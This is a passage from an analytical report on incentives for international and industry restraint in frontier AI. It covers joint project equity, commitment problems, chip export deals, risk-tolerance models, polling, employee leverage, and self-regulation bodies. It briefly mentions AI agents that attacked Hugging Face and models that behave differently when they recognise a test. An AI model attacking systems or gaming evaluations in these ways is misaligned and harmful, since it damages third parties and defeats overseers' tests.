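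| Who | Share of equity | What else they get |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Half the project's compute on its soil; control of most decisions |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | The other half of the compute; a say in major decisions |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Votes and access to frontier chips for countries, but not for companies |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Restricted access to models; trade in AI products; promises to respect their sovereignty |

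To stay in good standing, a country outside the project would have to avoid attacking members and get permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

The payments to outsiders would be modest at first. If the project distributed $1 trillion a year in profits, countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of it, or $100 billion, which is about $12 per person worldwide. That probably wouldn't persuade a country with a serious AI project to stop, though the promise of access and security might. If AGI made the world economy many times larger, a poor country's share of the same 10 per cent could exceed its present income.

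Partners would have most influence over major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to meet the voting threshold if all equity carried votes. But companies' shares carry none. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, the United States alone would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, more than two thirds. The main check on it would then be the need to persuade five other founders.

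Forethought thinks the United States might accept these limits to share the cost, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. America's partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, has perhaps the strongest bargaining position, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought calls the design tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

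### Why a winner would keep its promise

A leader may promise its partners generous payments before it has AGI because it needs their chips and money, but it may need neither afterward. Partners can foresee that it might then break its promise, so they may turn down an offer that would have benefited everyone.

Suppose the leader offers a country 20 a year for ten years to give up an AI project worth 100. Leaving interest aside, the offer is worth 200. But if the country expects the leader to stop paying after four years, the offer is worth only 80 to it, and it will refuse even if the leader intends to keep paying.

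Earlier agreements give partners reason to worry that they won't receive their share. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually haven't received the benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Like those countries, AI's suppliers would have to provide their inputs first and wait for the reward.

A winner might not be generous even if generosity would cost it very little. If its income grew a hundredfold, it could give away a tenth and still have ninety times its original income. But rich countries could already afford to give more than they do. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

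**Early transfers** would help. If the leader paid 60 at once and 14 a year for ten years, the total would still be 200, but the country would get 116 even if payments stopped after four years, so it would have reason to accept. But the leader would then worry that the country might take the 60 and restart its project. Justen suggests moving in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt a programme but not dismantle it until it saw the United States keep its side of the deal. Both sides could also put something valuable in escrow with a neutral party, which they would lose if they cheated.

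**Equity** gives partners a legal claim that grows with AI's value. It might protect them from a company's managers, since shareholders can sue. It offers less protection from the winner's government, which could change the law or take over the company.

**Joint control** is meant to stop the leader from using AGI alone. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. These controls are better than a written promise, but half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could try to disable the shutdown switches. The founders would also have to stop anyone from copying the weights while the model was running.

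**Compute on partners' soil** gives those partners something they can physically keep. If half the project's chips were abroad, a leader that broke its promises would lose half its capacity. Before AGI, it could lose the race as a result. After AGI, it might manage without those chips until it had built replacements at home, while its partners would need engineers, software and spare parts to keep the chips they held useful.

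O'Keefe warns that a recipient mustn't be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights, but the recipient worries that the leader will win and cut it off. The leader can cut off access to a model over the internet, which leaves the recipient unprotected, but it can't take back a copy of the weights. Cash is a better compromise because the leader can't easily take it back, and it doesn't directly give the recipient a dangerous system.

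Justen concedes that ordinary ways of making promises credible may fail as a country approaches a decisive strategic advantage. If its partners merely believed that it could soon break any agreement without consequences, they might refuse to sign one. The best time for the leading country to give partners real control is therefore while it still depends on them, but a country that doesn't expect AGI soon may see little reason to do so.

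### What buyers have given for American chips

Chip exports are an example of a government trading access to resources. The United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China in 2022. A later American rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large group in between. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal this rule before it took effect and replace it with something simpler. Access has since depended heavily on the US government's relations with each buyer.

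**China** was to pay money for American chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI. The chips would pass through the United States, which would collect a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, subject to security conditions, but the reported terms include no promise from China about how safely or quickly it would develop AI.

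Beijing then held back most of the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, all for chips marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended in October, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

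Offering a rival access to resources may not secure its cooperation, because the rival may refuse them. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. A rival that expects the leader to cut off supplies one day has reason to refuse them while it can still build its own. Chinese companies seem more willing to use American chips, since several obtained about 10,000 H200s each and others have rented American chips in foreign data centres.

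In November 2026 the United States moved to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies. Tang reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their users.

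The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. The US government's willingness to risk so much business suggests it already values control over compute more than access to some markets. But Nvidia's interim head, Colette Kress, said demand for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue, so the sacrifice may be smaller than the forecast suggests.

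**The United Arab Emirates** gave military help and investment in exchange for easier access to advanced chips. In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy these chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include the Emirati AI company G42 and American companies working in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its American investments of more than $1 trillion.

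These were partly rewards for past conduct, so it is hard to tell what new commitment the United States received for the chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, judged it unclear what the United States got in return. Private interests may also have played a part. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule promised favourable treatment to MGX, a state-backed fund. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a firm with ties to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks.

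Other partners have also tied themselves to the American supply chain. Saudi Arabia's data-centre plans depend on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warns that trouble at the company could complicate the whole region's ambitions. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). These neighbours are wary of each other, so the fact that both signed suggests that access to AI can be a strong attraction.

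In these deals, the United States has used chips to obtain money, investment and political support. The deals show that countries will give something for compute, but they are weak evidence that countries would accept strict limits on AI to get it.

### Whether sharing arms rivals and spreads misuse

Sharing capability could make AI more dangerous. A recipient could use a powerful model for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the giver couldn't take back a copy of the weights. If more countries could build frontier AI, more competitors might also have reason to cut safety tests. Dennis and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits.

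This worry has a precedent in Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which inspired the name of O'Keefe's plan. The programme shared civilian nuclear technology, and Justen notes that it may have helped nuclear weapons spread. He adds that paying countries to abandon their projects could encourage others to start one, because a country can demand more for giving up an advanced project.

The leader can reduce the danger by choosing what to share. It could offer a narrow model for medicine instead of a general one, or a general model one to three generations behind its best. It could let recipients use models over the internet, where it can filter requests and withdraw access. It could also rent out compute for running existing models while checking that nobody used it to train a new one. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended a similar compromise for the Gulf, with secure data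 centres and safeguards to keep the region from overtaking America in compute.

These precautions make misuse less likely but also make the offer less attractive to a country that wants independence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could use its control over access to extract political concessions. Refusing to share is also dangerous, since an excluded state may steal the technology, build its own with fewer precautions or threaten the leader's data centres.

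Defensive tools are easier to share. Better cyberdefences or earlier detection of epidemics can protect the giver as well as the receiver, though Justen cautions that stronger missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence. Giving money also avoids handing over a dangerous model, but the receiving government could spend it on chips or weapons. Paying citizens directly would make that harder and give them their own stake in the agreement, though their government might object to foreigners deciding who gets the money.

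## Whether individuals want what their employers and governments want

The people inside a country or a company stand to gain and lose very different amounts, although game theory usually treats the whole group as one player with one set of payoffs. Those who would benefit most from an agreement seldom negotiate it. For example, a government that accepts money or chips in return for restraint may not pass the benefits on to its citizens, even though they share the danger if AI goes wrong.

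### Citizens, researchers and company leaders

A citizen could die in an AI disaster, but she usually owns little of the companies that would profit from success. She also has almost no influence on her own. Suppose an international agreement would cut her risk of death by five percentage points. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives about $10 million as a typical American value for the life of a 40-year-old, so the agreement would be worth $500,000 to her. If her campaigning had a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing it about, the effort would be worth half a cent to her. A purely selfish citizen would therefore not campaign, however much she wanted the agreement. If she cared about each of 340 million Americans as much as herself, the effort would be worth about $1.7 million to her.

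A researcher has more influence but also more to lose. If she resigns in protest, she may give up a high salary and valuable shares, while her employer may need only a few weeks to replace her. She bears the whole loss herself for a short delay that benefits everyone. Curiosity is another reason to stay, because frontier developers have the most interesting problems and the largest computers. Her conscience may be a reason to leave, and so may concern for her reputation if scientists she respects condemn the work.

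The head of a frontier developer can change its course almost alone, but he may fear a rival's victory more than a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose he thinks his own AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and his rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If he is sure that one of them will build such a system, he should try to win. The rival may believe the reverse. They can't both be right, even if both are sincere, and their hurry may make both systems more dangerous.

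A citizen with no stake in either company would prefer both to slow down. She may not believe either leader's assurances. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, people choose how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate *g* and kills everyone with probability δ.

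Their well-being, or utility, depends on consumption, *c*:

u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the second term becomes log *c*. Jones gives death a utility of zero and sets the constant ū so that life is better than death. If γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility, however rich people get.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

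δ × v(*c*) < *g*

where v(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the cost of the first year is 6 per cent of consumption, so people should start. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less need for extra money. They should stop when v(*c*) reaches 10.

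| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, and people should never start, for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so we can't use the table to determine how much risk is acceptable. But it shows that two people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about what to do, because they value extra wealth differently.

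The acceptable risk falls so sharply because utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and average American consumption counted as 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and would be only 7 with infinite consumption. A single gamble between infinite consumption and death would therefore be worth taking only if the risk of death were below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. In a fuller version of the model, Jones gets half that, 7.1 per cent, because people would also grow richer without AI.

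Longer lives change the acceptable risk much more than money does. The next table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for 10 per cent growth. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Same lifespan | Doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

People who expect AI to cure ageing give up far more by accepting a pause than people who expect it only to make them richer. Extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have, but an extra century of life doesn't lose value in the same way.

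Jones also points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people. By his formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. The average American should accept up to 1.7 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 per cent. A halt to AI might therefore suit rich countries best, and poor ones might need compensation. But poor people have this reason to gamble only if AI's wealth reaches them.

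A state may be more cautious than its citizens because it cares about its own survival. An individual is equally likely to die whether there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a random tenth of the population dies, and Jones treats the two cases as equal. A government could recover from losing a tenth of its population but not from losing everyone.

But caring about future generations doesn't always make people more cautious. In one of Jones's examples, each generation has the same number of people and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who adds up everybody's years of life, now and in the future, would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake would not find this reasoning persuasive.

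### Why older and sicker people might want to hurry

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

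(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

People can also wait for AI to become safer before it is launched, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Suppose five more years of safety research would cut the risk of launching from 20 to 10 per cent. The table shows each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch.

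| Person | Chance of surviving five years | Launch now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy young adult | 99.5% | 80% | 90% |
| Average person | 96% | 80% | 86% |
| Seriously ill person | 60% | 80% | 54% |

The average risk of death comes from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. Anyone with more than an 11 per cent chance of dying within five years is better off with an immediate launch. A government that gave every citizen's life equal weight would wait, even if it cared nothing about future generations, but its sickest citizens would have good reason to object.

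Bostrom's calculations usually favour delays of less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. That supports a short pause much better than MIRI's treaty, which might last decades. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret programmes or lead governments to build totalitarian systems of control.

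The case for speed depends on leaving out people who aren't yet born. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work, which counted them, could justify very long delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", although at 58 he is old enough to worry about how long a delay might last.

National leaders also have personal interests, which may not match their country's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, so a long delay might be worse for each of them than for the average citizen. There is no sign that this has influenced either of them.

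Polls don't clearly show that older people want faster AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, which fits Bostrom's argument. But YouGov (2026) found that 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults. Older people may not expect AI to extend their lives, or they may worry more about their grandchildren than about themselves.

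### What Americans would give up for safety

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults. They found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats and just over half of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. But people who think this may still not want their own country to slow down alone.

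Support for caution is high when a question mentions only a modest drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

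The results are less consistent when the question makes clear that America could lose its lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters still chose stricter rules. But Americans were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable in a Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the same poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

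Wording explains some of these differences. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Campaigners and opponents could each quote the figure that suited them, but a majority supported oversight in every version.

In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 per cent of respondents wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than before. These answers fit a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. Reliable inspections could therefore help a government persuade its own voters, as well as its rival,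 to accept an agreement.

More capable AI hasn't yet made Americans much more worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year earlier. METR's time horizons grew several times longer over that year, but the change in concern is small enough to be chance. All these polls are of Americans, so they can't show whether Chinese citizens would support the same limits.

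### When public opinion changes policy

Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, even though Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent trust the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trust neither party to do a good job. Politicians have little reason to change course if voters who want slower AI don't know which party to choose.

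Polls also reveal little about how strongly people hold their views. Shortly before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. People can tell a pollster this without giving anything up, so a politician will worry more about the smaller number who would change their vote over it.

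Data centres give opponents of AI a more practical target. In a survey of 1,330 American citizens in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Residents can blame a particular building for their electricity bills and vote out the local politicians who approved it. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres also featured prominently in major races before the midterms.

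Local victories of this kind may slow one company without leading to any international restraint, because the developer can build in another state or in the Gulf. A treaty would need support in both Washington and Beijing, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Public opinion is therefore more likely to affect an AI agreement when leaders already want one and need political cover, or when a visible accident makes the danger hard to ignore.

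### Scientists who talk across borders

American and Chinese scientists can cooperate on AI safety and learn from each other without either country giving up capability or accepting a binding limit. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested technical exchanges on how to test whether people could lose control of a model. Researchers could also compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

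Such exchanges might also make a stricter agreement possible later. James Lewis, a former negotiator with China, told the same meeting that arms control wasn't yet suitable for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Scientists who ran the same tests could supply some of that data. If their results led a government to raise its estimate of the risk from 3 to 10 per cent, it might prefer joint restraint to racing, as in the earlier example.

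But scientists need their governments' permission for much of this. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that they have a "green light from the top". Knowledge useful for safety may also help a rival build better AI, so a government that expects a race has reason to restrict these exchanges just when they would be most valuable.

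Researchers who move abroad can keep countries in contact, but they also concentrate knowledge in the places they move to. Negele and colleagues find that little of the top AI talent works in Europe. European governments therefore can't expect their own researchers to have much direct influence over frontier development, even if they all want restraint.

Scientists can also address the public directly. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". A statement like this can show worried researchers that they aren't alone, which matters if each will act only when others do. But people can sign without changing what they do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the 2023 warning about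 extinction and kept building more powerful models.

### Whether employees could force restraint

Besides signing statements, employees can refuse to work, and companies can't develop AI without people who know how. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, which suggests that a fairly small group could slow its development by refusing.

Employees have used such power both for and against restraint. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, which also protected the value of the employees' shares. Scarce experts therefore won't necessarily use their power to slow AI down.

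The opposing claim is that this power fades as AI takes over the work, and AI already writes most of the leading developers' code. If half of a company's researchers refused to continue, progress would fall by half where people do all the work, but by only 10 per cent where AI does 80 per cent of it and can carry on without them.

This calculation assumes that AI's work doesn't depend on the people who have left. If the remaining 20 per cent of the work consists of choosing experiments and judging results, and AI can't do either, losing half the researchers could still cut progress by half. A small group with rare judgement would then have more power than a large group of programmers. The small group could organise more easily, but their employer could also buy them off more cheaply.

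METR's test of models that designed evaluations suggests that AI is catching up in judgement too. So experts may be able to slow development for now, but they probably can't count on keeping that power for long.

Even today, a walkout at one company might achieve little if the researchers joined a rival or a foreign developer overtook the company. Researchers who wanted to slow AI everywhere would need colleagues in other companies and countries to refuse to work too, and they would all have to trust one another not to take the vacant jobs.

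Employees whose work AI could do may still be able to warn outsiders, because whistleblowing takes access to information more than rare skills. But a company with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. Researchers who want lasting limits on their employers therefore have reason to demand them in contracts and laws while the companies still need their work.

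## Whether companies' commercial interests favour restraint

A careful company may lose customers to a less careful rival. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make carelessness expensive. Askell and colleagues think this is probably why drug companies don't cut safety testing to a minimum, even though they gain by reaching the market early. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and sometimes its developer can't either. An accident may also hurt people who never bought the product and so can't respond by switching to a competitor.

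A developer that delays a release for extra tests loses much less money if its rivals delay too. Suppose it has spent $10 billion training a model that will bring in $1.5 billion a month for a year, until a better model replaces it. It expects $18 billion in sales and $8 billion in profit. If it alone delays by three months, it loses $4.5 billion in sales, more than half its profit. If every developer delays by three months, the better model also arrives three months later, so the developer still gets its full year of sales.

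This argument assumes that being early is valuable. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In AI they can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says this can give 80 to 90 per cent of a frontier model's performance with far less computing power. If copying were always that easy, developers would gain little by rushing, but they would also have less reason to fund the next frontier model.

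### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, which here means that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. Let *p* be the probability that a developer's rival tests its model properly. Testing is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is the developer's payoff if both test, *b* if it tests alone, *c* if it rushes alone and *d* if both rush. In the stag hunt between two developers described earlier, these were 3, 0, 2 and 1, so a developer had to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would test. The table shows what happens if one payoff changes by a single point.

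| Factor | Meaning | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to test | *p* rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both test | *a* from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Testing alone costs little | *b* from 0 to 1 | Anything above 0% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains little | *c* from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if both rush | *d* from 1 to 0 | Anything above 0% |

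With these numbers, protecting a developer that tests alone does more good than increasing the reward for testing together, because a careful company's main fear is that its competitors won't test.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to build trust in 2025 by testing each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. When a company publishes results that favour a rival, others have some reason to believe its tests. But the tested models were already on sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). As AI improves, more of the danger comes from models that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research, which rivals can't check.

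AI developers should all have more to gain from customers' trust as models become more capable. Hospitals and banks will pay more for better models, but only if they trust them, and a scandal at one developer can damage trust in every developer's models.

A developer that pauses alone now falls behind its rivals faster than it once would have. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a developer that paused for three months could expect its rivals' horizons to grow by about 35 per cent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would grow by 78 per cent. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. If a leading developer believed such a promise from its rivals, it could slow down for safety with less fear of being overtaken.

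A company that rushes ahead alone may also gain a bigger advantage as AI speeds up AI research, though rivals' copying limits this advantage unless the company keeps its best model to itself.

As AI grows more capable, the harm it could do to everyone grows too, which favours cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Askell and colleagues warn that, for this reason, companies may give too little weight to the worst disasters.

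### What customers and recruits reward

Some customers reward caution more than others. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that governments and businesses will demand more safety than consumers, who know less about the product and don't bear all the harm it does. A developer that sells mainly to banks therefore has more commercial reason to be careful than one that makes its money from a free app. A company that uses its AI only internally, for example to target its advertisements, has no outside AI customers to satisfy.

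In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, and its rivals copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Caution could plausibly spread this way without any agreement, though the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The process works only for practices that recruits can see and rivals can afford to copy.

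Companies also have reason to care about common rules because a rival's accident can bring regulators' questions to them. After the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission sent questions to many uninvolved companies. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, called for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They asked organisations to strengthen their defences, which costs AI developers little and may bring some of them business.

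Liability could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. CNAS recommends that legislators decide in advance who is liable for AI accidents and encourage an insurance market. Insurers would have reason to charge careless developers more, which would reward caution before any disaster happened. Neither measure would do much about a disaster too large for any company or insurer to cover.

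### Investors and competition law

Investors who expect rapid growth discourage companies from slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion while Amodei was calling for slower progress. In a separate newsletter, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

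Amodei's proposal could also suit Anthropic commercially, because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader ahead. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions and still win. But smaller rivals have good reason to ask who would decide how fast AI development may go.

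Competition law makes it hard for companies to agree on a limit themselves. Governments forbid rivals from fixing prices or jointly holding back products because such deals usually hurt customers. A joint delay for safety tests might protect customers, but it closely resembles the deals these laws forbid. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

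In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let American AI companies share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A narrow exemption for threat reports would be hard to abuse, but it wouldn't allow a joint slowdown. One broad enough to allow a slowdown would give a few companies power over how fast the whole industry moves.

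### A standards body run by the leaders

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies are copying FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. They haven't said how the authority would punish members that broke the rules.

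The history of self-regulation suggests that industry schemes work better when a government regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Most observers consider the nuclear institute more successful, probably in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but settled for a private body when the White House plan stalled.

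The White House plan also shows how much companies' interests depend on what they sell. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays a report that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it.

Chip makers sell to every side in an AI race, so they earn more when developers hurry, whoever wins. CNAS notes that chip companies have already made large revenues, while AI developers are still looking for reliable profits. A treaty that capped training would hurt Nvidia directly, but a rule requiring more safety tests would cost it almost nothing, because tests need chips too. Chip makers may therefore accept rules about how developers behave but resist limits on how much compute developers can buy.

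Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The developers can't then withdraw a dangerous model or watch how people use it, and CNAS points out that a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Rules that require developers to monitor users could make the open-weight business impossible. But a slowdown at the frontier might help these developers by giving them time to catch up.

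The new authority's first round of evaluations will probably not cover open-weight developers, though its standards could later apply to them if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will shut them out of writing the rules. The leading developers worry instead that an open-weight company could skip costly tests and offer a similar model for less.

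### What the Frontier Model Forum has achieved

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have cooperated through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, since July 2023. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that the companies wanted to reduce the risks of the most advanced models and support common standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, a month after the Forum's AI Safety Fund began making research grants.

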